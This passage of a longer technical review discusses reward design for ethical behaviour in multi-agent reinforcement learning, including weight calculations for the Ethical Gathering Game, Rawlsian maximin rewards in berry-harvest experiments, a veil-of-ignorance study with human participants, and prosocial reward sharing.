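Each policy's total reward, plotted against the weight $w$, is a straight line. Its height at $w = 0$ is the individual return, and its slope is the ethical return. The line for using the bin is $0.59 + 2.4w$, which crosses the flat line at 2.27 when $w = 0.7$. It is the steepest of the three, so using the bin has the highest total reward at every larger weight. In an environment designed this way, a Q-learning agent learned to use the bin.

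The general proof works the same way with more lines. Take an ethical policy $\pi$ and an unethical one $\rho$. Since $\pi$ is already as good as possible on both penalties and bonuses, $\rho$ must have a strictly lower ethical return $V_e = V_N + V_E$. The line for $\pi$ is therefore steeper, and is above the line for $\rho$ at every weight greater than

$$\frac{V_0(\rho) - V_0(\pi)}{V_e(\pi) - V_e(\rho)},$$

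where $V_0$ is the individual return. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. A finite world has only finitely many of these, so one of the crossing points must be the largest. Above that weight no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. But a finite Markov decision process always has at least one optimal deterministic policy, so that policy must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical return, which means that the weight adds the same amount to each of them and the individual return decides which one wins. The winner is best-ethical.

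The proof assumes that the world is finite and that at least one ethical policy exists. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues link the second requirement to the maxim "ought implies can". Strictly read, the Ethical Gathering Game fails this requirement because of the take-and-donate cycle.

The proof also doesn't give a practical way to find the weight. An agent in the Ethical Gathering Game has seven actions in each of 18,432 states, which makes $7^{18{,}432}$ deterministic policies, a number with more than 15,000 digits. The 2021 algorithm avoids checking them all by computing only the policies that are best at some positive weight, which form part of the *convex hull*. Their lines form the top edge of the plot. The algorithm then picks out the ethical policies and solves for a weight at which they are best.

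### Adding a second agent

With two agents, a policy that is the best reply to one partner can be a poor reply to another. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem by limiting their theorem to games where every agent has a policy that is best-ethical no matter what the others do.

The existence argument then carries over. For each policy the others might follow, any alternative to an agent's best-ethical policy either has the same ethical return and no higher individual return, or has a lower ethical return, in which case a large enough weight makes it worse overall. There are finitely many combinations of deterministic policies, so some single weight is large enough for all of them. At that weight, behaving ethically is a dominant policy for every agent.

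To compute the weight, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the game into single-agent problems.

1. They fix the other agent's behaviour. Any behaviour will do if the assumption holds, so they had it stand still for the whole game.
2. They solve each agent's problem lexicographically, with ethics first. Together the two solutions form the target, a pair of policies that the finished environment should make agents learn.
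3. They fix the other agent again, this time at its target policy, and find the smallest weight at which the remaining agent's target policy becomes its best choice.
4. They take the larger of the two weights and use it for both agents.

With the box that holds five apples, Agent 1 needed a weight of 2.6 and Agent 2 needed 1.6, so both used the larger weight, 2.6. The same steps gave 2.2 for the one-apple box and 1.9 for the fifteen-apple box. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not explain why the middle size needs the largest weight. The calculation took about an hour per box, and training the agents afterwards took 24 hours.

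They say they expected the higher figure for Agent 1 because it is the less efficient picker. But it is mainly Agent 2's donations that save Agent 1. If 1.6 is enough to make Agent 2 donate, the increase from 1.6 to 2.6 has the odd effect of making the poorer agent donate, mostly when Agent 2 already has all the apples it needs.

Step 3 finds a weight at which an agent behaves ethically *while the other already does*, but the same weight also has to work when the other doesn't. This is plausible for a rescue from a shallow pond, an example that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues borrow from Singer, because one rescuer is enough. It fails for the heavy gate that takes two agents to lift. An agent whose partner is already lifting needs little encouragement, but an agent whose partner refuses would need a reward for trying to lift a gate that won't move. A weight found in step 3 would be too small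 for the second case.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues argue informally that both conditions hold in the apple game. Their example of two well-fed agents illustrates this well, but a proof would have to cover every state. They also say that testing for dominant equilibria in Markov games is still an open problem, so a designer with a new game generally can't check whether the theorem applies.

### The price of a turn

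All the computed weights, including Agent 2's 1.6, are above 1.43, the weight at which a single donation breaks even. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do not discuss the gap, but a short calculation from their rules explains most of it. Donating takes a turn that the agent could have spent picking apples, and the agents discount future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step, so a reward twenty steps away counts for about 1% of its value.

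Suppose an agent has a surplus, the box has room, and the next square holds an apple that nobody else can reach in time. Let $d = 0.7w - 1$ be the reward for donating. Donating first and then picking the apple is worth $d + 0.8$, while picking first and then donating is worth $1 + 0.8d$. The agent donates first only if $d$ is greater than 1, which requires a weight $w$ above 2.86. If the apple is two steps away, the two values are $d + 0.64$ and $0.8 + 0.64d$, so a weight above about 2.06 is enough. With no apples nearby, the required weight falls towards 1.43.

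The published weights lie inside this range. An agent with a weight of 2.6 will donate before walking two squares to an apple, but it will pick up an adjacent apple before donating. Strictly, then, 2.6 is slightly too low, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues describe the target policy as donating any surplus immediately, and their definition of dominance covers every state. A one-step delay is unlikely to hurt a hungry agent, so the shortfall matters much more for the theorem than in practice.

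### Why not change the learner?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues change the environment so that the agents learn from a single reward, rather than keeping the two rewards separate and giving the agents an algorithm that puts ethics first. They have two reasons. A single reward is easier to learn from, because ordinary algorithms and their convergence proofs apply. The designer of an environment also may not control the agents in it. If other people bring their own agents, some may choose an algorithm that puts the individual reward first, and Agent 1 then starves. This second reason comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics about writing rules for people whose preferences you have to take as given.

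The argument for changing the environment is strong when the designer controls real payments and much weaker when owners train their agents on their own machines. A city's congestion charge changes what drivers pay, whatever they care about, and the operator of a simulated market could do something similar with fees and credits. But if the ethical reward is only a number in a training program, an owner who can choose the learning algorithm can probably also delete that number.

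The experiment with ethics first is less favourable to the weighted sum than it looks. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues attribute the efficient agent's smaller harvest to the use of a single-agent algorithm with two agents, where it is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their own theory, in which each agent has a policy that is best-ethical whatever the other does and can therefore learn it alone. Another possible cause is noise in the ethical estimates. A strict lexicographic learner uses the individual reward only to break ties between actions of equal ethical value. Estimates from trial and error rarely tie exactly, so small errors in the ethical estimates can decide choices that should have depended on apples. Some lexicographic methods allow for this with *slack*, a permitted shortfall on the first objective, and including one would have made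 the comparison more useful.

*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues) extends the approach from one moral value to an ordered list of them. Its example is an autonomous vehicle with three values: safety, comfort and achievement (the vehicle's own task). The behaviour the vehicle learns depends on the order of these values, so a designer who wants beneficence alongside other values would have to rank them before computing any weights.

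### A larger map

The exact method does not scale. In bigger worlds, agents see only part of the map, a dominant ethical policy may not exist, and the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies (Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2024, *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

They therefore settle for an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent, by changing its policy alone, could raise its ethical return by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$, or raise its individual return by more than $\varepsilon$ without becoming less ethical. They also combine penalties and bonuses into one ethical return instead of requiring the best of each. This removes the technical problem that the Ethical Gathering Game has no ethical policy, but an agent can still raise its ethical return by incurring penalties if doing so brings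 large enough bonuses.

In the exact theory, any weight above the minimum works equally well. Mayoral Macau and colleagues give three reasons to look for a small weight anyway. Rewards may cost money to pay out, a designer should interfere as little as possible, and very large rewards destabilise the training of neural networks, so agents may neglect their own task.

In *Automated Ethical Design of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) tested the approach with five agents on a 16-by-32 grid. Each agent sees a 9-by-9 area and needs fifteen apples, and the box holds ten. Two agents always pick an apple they step on, while the other three often fail and the apple is lost.

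The five-agent game is a much harder test than the two-agent game, where Agent 1 needed only a little help. Without an ethical reward in training, the five agents never all survived. The three inefficient agents had average individual returns between −498.6 and −499.5. An agent loses 1 for every step it spends below the threshold and a game lasts 500 steps, so these agents were hungry for almost the whole game and gathered only about one apple each. With the ethical reward, all five agents survived in every game.

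To find the weight, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained one set of agents with a weight of 10, which they took to be more than enough, and another with a weight of 0. They then worked out where each agent's two totals cross. For Agent 5, an efficient one, the condition is

$$-164.65 + 15.33w > -125.33 - 0.28w,$$

which holds for weights above about 2.5. No other agent had a later crossing, so they added a small margin and trained again at 2.6. (The match with the two-agent game is a coincidence, since the map, the threshold and the box are all different.) The new agents had nearly the same ethical returns as those trained with a weight of 10, and every one of the five had a better individual return. This supports the case for a small weight.

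The crossing point is based on comparing a world where agents donate with one where nobody does. The inefficient agents are better off in the first world at any weight, so by this measure they need no incentive. But an agent deciding whether to donate could also keep its apples while the others go on giving. That temptation can affect the result only when the agents train again at the new weight, so retraining is an essential part of the method. One successful run is fairly weak evidence that the temptation is gone.

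### Searching for the weight by halves

Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025), in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, made the game even harder in some respects. Each agent needs forty apples, and the box holds fifteen. Efficient agents have an 85% chance of gathering an apple, and inefficient ones have a 15% chance. One version has two efficient agents and three inefficient ones, and the other has four efficient agents and one inefficient one. Each version has more than $10^{64}$ states.

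They begin by training a *reference policy* with a lexicographic algorithm, ethics first, which they built for several agents at once. Then they look for the smallest weight at which agents with a single combined reward behave about as ethically as the reference. A weight $w$ passes if agents trained with it satisfy

$$\left| \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left( V_e^i - V_{e,\text{ref}}^i \right) \right| < 4,$$

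where $V_e^i$ is agent $i$'s ethical return and $V_{e,\text{ref}}^i$ is what it gets under the reference policy.

The binary search starts with the interval from 0 to 10 and tests the weight at the midpoint. It keeps the lower half if the weight passes and the upper half if it fails, and repeats until the interval is no wider than 0.2. The final intervals imply this sequence of tests.

| Test | Two efficient agents | Four efficient agents |
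|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 passes | 5 passes |
| 2 | 2.5 passes | 2.5 passes |
| 3 | 1.25 fails | 1.25 fails |
| 4 | 1.875 fails | 1.875 passes |
| 5 | 2.1875 fails | 1.5625 fails |
| 6 | 2.34375 fails | 1.71875 passes |

The chosen weights are the lowest that passed, which are 2.5 and about 1.72.

The method is simple and requires little of the environment, but it assumes that every weight below some point fails and every weight above it passes. Training results depend partly on chance, so a single test can mislead the search. If the agents trained at 1.875 in the first version had happened to do well, the search would have moved into the lower half and never returned to 2.5. Repeating each test a few times would reduce this risk but would take several times as much computation.

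The amount of training required is already considerable. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report 420 million steps for each version. That is exactly six runs at their average of 70 million, so the total seems to leave out another 80 million steps that went into the reference policies. The method based on crossing points needed three runs of 40 million steps in its own version of the game. The two games differ too much for a fair comparison, but crossing points could require less training because they use the size of the returns, while a binary search uses only whether each run passes or fails.

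With the weights fixed, Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained new agents that learn independently, each with its own neural networks. This is a sensible check because the environment is supposed to work for learners the designer doesn't control. It matters more here than in the two-agent game because ethical behaviour is no longer provably dominant. The definition requires only that *at least one* Nash equilibrium be best-ethical, so agents could in principle settle into a different one.

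They mostly didn't. The figures below are the percentages of games in which all five agents reached forty apples.

| Agents | Two efficient | Four efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 100% | 99% |
| New agents, ethical reward | 100% | 98% |
| New agents, no ethical reward | 10% | 66% |

This is a large effect in the version with two efficient agents, and the best evidence so far that a donation bonus can keep a group alive when most of its members need help. The other version is a weaker test than it was meant to be. The whole group, including its one inefficient agent, survived in two games out of three without any ethical reward to encourage donation, although Mayoral-Macau and colleagues say that inefficient agents there cannot survive without help from efficient ones.

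### The agent that the sum overlooks

Survival only requires reaching a threshold, and the returns are less encouraging. These returns are for four efficient agents and one inefficient agent, and each is an average over 2,000 games.

| Return | Reference policy | New agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical, four efficient agents together | 28.22 | 29.25 |
| Ethical, inefficient agent | 0.83 | 0.00 |
| **Ethical, all five** | **29.05** | **29.25** |
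| Individual, four efficient agents together | 75.10 | 78.50 |
| Individual, inefficient agent | −7.93 | −18.10 |
| **Individual, all five** | **67.17** | **60.40** |

The new agents' ethical returns differ from the reference by 0.20 in total, well within the summed test's limit of 4. But the individual return of the one agent that needs help has fallen by more than ten points. That agent still reaches forty apples in nearly every game, so it must go hungry for longer, gather fewer apples, or both. With 2,000 games on each side, chance within the games can't explain a drop this large.

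Mayoral-Macau and colleagues notice that the inefficient agents gather less. They explain that the efficient agents learned to pick faster than they did under the reference policy and left fewer apples for the rest. They also say that the new policies achieve better individual returns than the reference. That is true of the efficient agents taken together, but the total for all five agents fell, including in the version with two efficient agents (from 29.08 to 23.98). They describe the returns as within the tolerance of 4, which is true of the ethical returns but not of the inefficient agent's individual return.

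The ethical weight may not be the cause of the inefficient agent's low return. All agents shared one set of networks under the reference policy, whereas the new agents each trained their own, which may make it easier for the strong agents to specialise in picking. The table also has no returns for agents trained without an ethical reward, so the inefficient agent may well be better off than it would have been with no donations. The comparison shows only that it does much worse than under the policy the designers chose as their standard.

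The test could not have caught this, for two reasons. First, it adds up the agents' ethical returns, so one agent's extra donations can cancel another's shortfall. With a tolerance of 4, the group would still pass if one of the four efficient agents cut its ethical return by more than half and the others stayed the same. Second, and more basically, agents earn ethical return by giving, so an agent that mainly receives adds almost nothing to the sum. The inefficient agent accounts for under 3% of the reference total, and the test doesn't measure its hunger.

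Checking each agent separately would help with the cancelling and require no further training. If each agent got a fifth of the tolerance, 0.8, the inefficient agent in this version would narrowly fail, and so would four of the five agents in the other version. But a stricter test of ethical returns would still measure only how much agents donate. To find out whether the donations do any good, a designer would also have to set a minimum individual return for the worst-off agent and reject any weight that leaves that agent below it.

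## Helping the worst-off: two harvest experiments

A bonus for donating rewards an agent for giving, no matter who receives. In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) instead give their agents, called RAWL·E, extra reward when the worst-off member of the group becomes better off. The idea comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a society with unequal shares should give priority to those who have least. It is usually called *maximin*, short for maximising the minimum. In a separate experiment, human volunteers chose whether an AI assistant should follow maximin or maximise the total harvest.

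### Berries out of reach

Four agents forage on a small grid that starts with 12 berries. On its turn an agent can move, eat a berry from its bag, or throw one to another agent across the grid. Whenever an agent eats a berry, a new one grows at a random spot. An agent's health falls a little at every step and rises with each berry it eats. An agent dies when its health reaches zero.

Woodgate and colleagues built two versions of the harvest. In the *capabilities harvest*, agents are unequal in what they can do, like the good and bad pickers of the Ethical Gathering Game. Only short agents can see the berries on the ground, and only tall agents can see the berries in trees. In the *allotment harvest*, agents are unequal in what they start with. Each agent can pick only from its own plot in a community garden, and some plots grow more berries than others.

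Every RAWL·E agent observes the well-being of all the others, so it can see who needs a berry most. In the Ethical Gathering Game, Agent 2 had to donate without knowing whether Agent 1 was hungry.

### Turning maximin into a number

An agent's well-being is the number of steps it could survive without finding more food:

$$v = \frac{\text{health} + 0.1 \times \text{berries in its bag}}{0.01}$$

Eating a berry restores 0.1 health and each step uses 0.01, so a berry provides enough health for ten steps. Eating one doesn't change an agent's well-being, because well-being already counts the berries in its bag. Throwing a berry transfers those ten steps from one agent to another.

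After each action, the agent looks up the lowest well-being in the group before the action, $v_{\min,t}$, and the lowest after it, $v_{\min,t+1}$. It then gives itself a reward or penalty:

$$F = \begin{cases} +0.4 & \text{if } v_{\min,t+1} > v_{\min,t} \\ 0 & \text{if } v_{\min,t+1} = v_{\min,t} \\ -0.4 & \text{if } v_{\min,t+1} < v_{\min,t} \end{cases}$$

The agent adds $F$ to its ordinary reward and learns from the sum, using a neural-network version of Q-learning. Only the direction of the change matters, so an agent earns 0.4 whether it adds one step or ten to the poorest agent's life.

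Woodgate and colleagues describe the penalty in two inconsistent ways. Their formula penalises an agent when the minimum falls, so it discourages making things worse, which is close to non-maleficence. But where they list the rewards, they say the agent is penalised when it could have raised the minimum and did something else, which makes helping a duty.

The table shows the difference in what a healthy agent earns on a single turn for the ways it can use a berry while another agent is worst-off. The first row is the baseline, a society of ordinary learners with no maximin term.

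| Rule | Throw to the worst-off | Throw to someone else | Eat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| RAWL·E, penalty if the minimum falls | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| RAWL·E, penalty for a missed chance | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Under the formula, helping the worst-off beats eating by 0.1. Under the other description it wins by 0.5, a much stronger push.

If the program updates health in the order the paper lists, the formula also penalizes the poorest agent for its own hunger. Each turn that agent takes without finding food reduces its well-being by a step, which lowers the group's minimum and triggers the 0.4 penalty. When it picks a berry for itself, it raises the minimum and receives the bonus. In the longer version of the paper, Woodgate and colleagues compare the bonus to happiness from helping others and the penalty to guilt, but neither comparison fits an agent that is rewarded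 or penalized for a change in its own well-being.

### What the baseline already earns

The table shows that the baseline agents earn 0.5 for every throw. They already have a donation bonus, so the experiment tests what maximin adds to one. This makes it a more demanding comparison than the usual one with purely selfish agents. (It also means that two well-fed baseline agents can keep earning 0.5 by throwing one berry back and forth.)

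RAWL·E agents can earn rewards that baseline agents can't, so Woodgate and colleagues reduced some of the RAWL·E agents' other rewards and penalties to avoid what they call obvious results. Picking or eating a berry earns a RAWL·E agent 0.8 instead of 1.0, and the penalty for a failed action, such as throwing with an empty bag, is 0.1 instead of 0.2.

This adjustment seems to do more harm than good. The experiment measures well-being, berries eaten and survival, none of which go up just because an agent receives more reward. But a lower reward for eating makes throwing relatively more attractive, even without the maximin term. The RAWL·E society differs from the baseline in two ways, and either could explain some of the extra sharing. A third society, with the lower rewards but no maximin term, would have separated the two effects.

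### From habits to norms

Woodgate and colleagues also wanted to know whether helping becomes a social norm, a standard of behaviour that the group shares. Each agent records its behaviour as if-then rules, with a condition and an action. Every rule has a fitness score,

$$\text{fitness} = \text{times used} \times \text{reward} \times \lambda^{\text{age}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a decay rate, so that old rules fade. When an agent's list is too long, it drops the least fit rules. A rule counts as a norm once 90% of the agents have it, which in a group of four means all of them.

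One norm that emerged among RAWL·E agents was to throw a berry to a neighbour with low well-being when the agent has high health and a medium number of berries. Norms that end in a throw were used more often than in the baseline, averaging 41.94 uses against 26.32 in the allotment harvest and 26.58 against 14.61 in the capabilities harvest. Their fitness was also higher, partly because fitness includes the maximin bonus. The norms record what the agents have learned, but the published algorithm chooses actions from the learned values alone, so all the pressure to help comes through the reward.

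### More days left, but hardly more berries

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 test games of up to 50 steps for each society. They used a Mann-Whitney U test to check whether values tended to be higher in one society than in another, and counted a result as significant if $p < 0.01$. They also report Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

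| Measure | Capabilities: baseline → RAWL·E | $d$ | Allotment: baseline → RAWL·E | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini ratio, well-being | 0.12 → 0.07 | 1.58 | 0.20 → 0.10 | 1.58 |
| Gini ratio, berries eaten | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.14 → 0.06 | 1.32 |
| Worst-off, well-being | 5.81 → 7.69 | 3.71 | 7.18 → 10.82 | 3.09 |
| Worst-off, berries eaten | 3.62 → 3.98 | 0.15 | 3.79 → 4.50 | 0.27 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 → 37.05 | 0.45 | 51.50 → 59.80 | 0.64 |
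| Total berries eaten | 16.52 → 16.96 | 0.04 | 18.94 → 20.60 | 0.14 |
| Length of game | 38.07 → 40.50 | 0.18 | 47.36 → 48.19 | 0.11 |

The best result is for the worst-off agent, whose well-being rose by about half in the allotment harvest and by about a third in the capabilities harvest. Inequality also fell, which was an improvement because the poorest agent ended up with more and the total didn't shrink. Woodgate and colleagues think the effect was weaker in the capabilities harvest because the agents were crowded and had to walk around one another to reach berries.

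The worst-off agent ate slightly more berries, and so did the group, but neither difference was significant in either version. In their summary, Woodgate and colleagues cite higher berry consumption as the sign that total welfare improved. Their test doesn't support that, although total well-being did rise significantly in the allotment harvest.

The very large values of $d$ also need careful interpretation. The paper's plots show the minimum at each step averaged over all 2,000 games, which removes most of the variation between games. If the test used those averages, a $d$ above 3 indicates that the difference is consistent over time, but it is much less informative about how often the poorest agent would be better off in a single game. The same averaging could help explain the weak result for berries, since a running count that starts at zero varies widely over time in any society.

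Game length is an even weaker measure of how the poorest agent fared. A game ends early only when all four agents have died, so its length is the lifetime of the last survivor. Three agents could starve in the first ten steps without shortening the game, so a survival rate would have been more informative. The increase in game length was statistically significant but negligible by the paper's own scale.

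The reported settings also don't match the results. An agent that starts with 5.0 health and loses 0.01 per step lives for 500 steps without eating, so no agent could die in a 50-step game. Even the harshest combination of values that Woodgate and colleagues say they tried lets an agent live for 50 steps without eating. Yet games in the capabilities harvest ended after 38 steps on average, so the results must come from settings or rules that the paper doesn't give. The comparison between societies can still hold if both had the same settings and rules, but readers can't work out from the paper how much food an extra 3.64 steps of well-being represents.

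### One berry, three possible recipients

Maximin matters most when it and other rules lead to different choices about whom to help. Suppose a well-fed agent has one berry to give away and three others could use it. Unlike in the harvest games, the berry benefits some agents more than others, and the giver has to walk to the recipient. Agent A is ill and benefits little from food. Agent B is hungry but healthy. Agent C is comfortable and stands next to the giver. A donation bonus of 0.5 loses 10% of its value for each step the giver walks.

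| Recipient | Steps left to live | Steps gained from the berry | Walk | Lowest in the group afterwards | Value of the donation bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 3 | 2 | **23** | 0.41 |
| B | 60 | **10** | 1 | 20 | 0.45 |
| C | 200 | 5 | 0 | 20 | **0.50** |

Maximin favours giving the berry to A, because only that gift raises the minimum. Total welfare favours giving it to B, who benefits most from it. An agent with a fixed donation bonus gives it to C, because C is nearest.

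The donation bonus gives the worst answer because it rewards the agent for helping whoever is most convenient. Choosing between A and B is harder. If the berry gave A half a step and B a hundred, maximin would still favour A, and few people would agree. But a rule that only maximises the total would leave A to starve whenever someone else digested berries slightly better.

In Woodgate and colleagues' own games, this conflict can't arise from a single throw. A berry is worth ten steps to everyone, so throwing one leaves total well-being unchanged, whoever receives it. Maximin can therefore determine who gets the berry without lowering the total, which makes this about the most favourable setting for it.

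Maximin also has trouble with ties. If a fourth hungry agent had 20 steps left, like A, giving the berry to A would leave the minimum at 20. The giver would earn no bonus, even though A would be just as hungry as without the tie. Raising the minimum would take two gifts, and only the second would earn a bonus.

### Maximin against its rivals

Woodgate and Ajmeri (2025) later trained societies of agents on several principles in *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour*. Each agent can gather berries of only one colour, and some colours are more plentiful than others. Egoistic agents learn from the ordinary reward alone. Utilitarian agents get extra reward when the total rises, maximin agents when the minimum rises, and egalitarian agents when the group's holdings move closer to the average. A fifth type, PriENE, averages the signals from the different principles.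 The figures below are berries eaten, averaged over 1,000 games of up to 200 steps.

| Society | Worst-off | Total | Best-off | Length of game | Gini ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic | 2.06 | 69.12 | 35.48 | 95.08 | 0.43 |
| Maximin | 2.09 | 79.51 | 37.95 | 106.20 | 0.42 |
| Utilitarian | 1.96 | 77.14 | 42.90 | 100.55 | 0.48 |
| Egalitarian | 3.23 | 65.82 | 29.28 | 94.83 | 0.38 |
| PriENE | 2.81 | 78.64 | 35.00 | 106.85 | 0.37 |

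Maximin was meant to help the worst-off agent but made no clear difference. The worst-off maximin agent ate 2.09 berries, against 2.06 among the egoists. A longer version of the paper, in the *Proceedings of the Third International Workshop on Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems 2025*, gives standard deviations above 2 for both figures, so the gap of 0.03 is well within chance. Maximin agents had the highest total, slightly above that of the utilitarian agents, which were rewarded for maximizing it. The egalitarian agents helped the worst-off most but had the lowest total.

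This result is consistent with the first experiment, where the worst-off agent also didn't eat significantly more. The clear gains there were in well-being, which the later paper doesn't report. Together, the two experiments provide no good evidence that a maximin reward helps the poorest agent eat more.

One likely reason is that the signal is too rare. A maximin agent's gift counts only if it goes to the worst-off agent and no other agent is equally badly off. The egalitarian measure adds up everyone's distance from the average, so many more gifts affect it and the agent has more to learn from. Woodgate and Ajmeri emphasise PriENE, which came first or second on every measure except the best-off agent's share. They call these results preliminary, and they haven't yet tested groups whose members follow different principles.

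Ajmeri has since turned to the question of where a group's norms should come from. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) describe the problem of keeping a system's norms in line with its members' values as both change, in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*. On that view, a designer who builds maximin into every agent still needs to revisit that choice as values and norms change.

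### Choosing a rule before knowing your place

Rawls supported maximin with a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will have in it. Nobody can then favour their own position, and Rawls argued that they would choose to protect the worst-off. The economist John Harsanyi predicted that they would instead choose whatever gives the highest overall return.

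Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with a harvest. They recruited 2,508 UK residents for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from four fields, some dense and some sparse, with help from an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, though participants in four of the studies believed the bots were human. Participants expected a bonus for each tree in their own field.

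Each participant chose the assistant's rule for the whole group. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping in the dense fields, or collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Participants in the veil condition chose before learning which field was theirs, while those in the control condition already knew.

Participants behind the veil could get any of the fields, so anyone who cared only about their expected bonus should have picked the largest total, but many participants didn't. The table gives the odds of choosing to help the worst-off in the veil condition relative to the control.

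| Study | Recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% interval) | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) | 0.003 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) | 0.002 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) | 0.036 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the others were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) | 0.049 |
| 5 | 235 | Rules labelled only A and B | not significant | 0.21 |

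The two large studies are the best guide to the size of the effect. If 40% of people who know which field is theirs chose to help the worst-off, an odds ratio of 2.6 would raise that to about 63%. The first study's odds ratio of 9.3 is less reliable because it comes from a small sample and has a very wide interval.

The fifth study suggests that the veil's effect may depend on wording. Participants saw bar charts of who would get what, without descriptions, and the veil no longer had a clear effect. Weidinger and colleagues think people need a principle in words before they reason about it morally. They may be right, but the word "disadvantaged" also invites sympathy, and with fewer than 200 people in the analysis, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

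After the harvest, participants got a new field at random and said which rule they would want for another round. In study 2, among participants who would now gain by switching, 66% of those in the veil group who had chosen to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% in the control group. For those who had chosen the largest total, the figures were 29% and 33%, so the veil didn't make people more likely to keep their choice in general. The second round was hypothetical, however, so participants gave up no money by keeping their choice.

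Weidinger and colleagues argue that the veil works by making people think about fairness. In study 1, whether a participant mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% or less for political views. This is suggestive, but participants gave their explanations after choosing, so those who helped the worst-off may have cited fairness to justify their choice.

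*Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024), a study of social preferences, notes that in the wider literature some experiments find that a veil of ignorance changes decisions, while others find mixed effects or none. When there is an effect, people tend to become more generous.

Participants in the tree harvest also had only two rules to choose from. In the best-known earlier experiments, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five to agree unanimously on a principle for dividing income. Weidinger and colleagues report that those experiments found support for hybrid rules, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then aim for a high total. A hybrid would suit the apple and berry games well, because the food an agent needs to survive is a natural minimum. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing hybrid rules for AI assistants. *Normative Common Ground Replication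 (NormCoRe)* (2026), a study of norms in groups of AI agents, uses Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment as its human baseline.

### Is maximin beneficence at all?

One could object that helping the worst-off is a matter of justice rather than beneficence. Medical ethics separates the two, and *AI4People*, a framework of ethical principles for AI, follows it in treating the distribution of resources as a matter of justice. Rawls also did not mean his principles to guide an individual forager's choices. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, an article on Rawls and AI, quotes his requirement that social and economic inequalities be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", and explains that his principles apply to the basic structure of society.

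An agent with one berry and three hungry neighbours can't decide who gets it from beneficence alone, because "act for the good of others" doesn't specify which others. A reward function that doesn't specify this either will still favour some recipient, as the donation bonus did when it led the agent to give the berry to the nearest neighbour. Some principle has to determine the recipient, and need is a better basis than distance.

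This reply succeeds, but it only justifies maximin as a rule for choosing among recipients. Maximin fails as a test of whether an act is beneficent, because it misses some beneficent acts and rewards some that aren't. An agent that saves the second-poorest member of the group from starvation has clearly done good, but it earns no maximin bonus because the minimum hasn't changed. The poorest agent earns that bonus by feeding itself, which helps nobody else.

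The RAWL·E reward handles the first case reasonably well because it keeps the baseline's 0.5 for any throw, which encourages giving, and adds 0.4 if the throw helps the worst-off, which encourages agents to give to them. A designer who wanted the second part to measure only help to others could grant it when an agent raises the minimum among the *other* agents, so that the poorest agent would not earn a bonus for feeding itself.

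## Agents that value other agents' rewards: the Harvest and Cleanup games

A donation bonus works only if the designer knows in advance that donating helps. Alternatively, the designer can make each agent's reward depend partly on the other agents' rewards, without specifying which acts are good. Each agent then learns by trial and error which acts raise its reward. Researchers have tested this mainly in two games, Harvest and Cleanup, where agents collect far more apples if they look after a shared resource.

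### A share in the other agent's reward

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give the simplest version for two agents. If $r_i$ is an agent's own reward and $r_j$ is its partner's, the agent learns from

$$u_i = (1-p)\,r_i + p\,r_j.$$

A selfish agent has $p = 0$, and an agent with $p = 0.5$ counts both rewards equally. Dividing the combined reward by $1-p$ gives the agent's own reward plus the other's reward multiplied by $p/(1-p)$.

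In the apple-giving game from the first section, giving lowers the giver's reward by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. Giving changes $u_i$ by $-(1-p) + 3p = 4p - 1$, so it increases $u_i$ when $p$ is above a quarter. The last three columns show $u_i$ for the first agent.

| First agent | Second agent | Rewards | $p = 0$ | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives | Gives | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
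| Keeps | Gives | 3, −1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gives | Keeps | −1, 3 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keeps | Keeps | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

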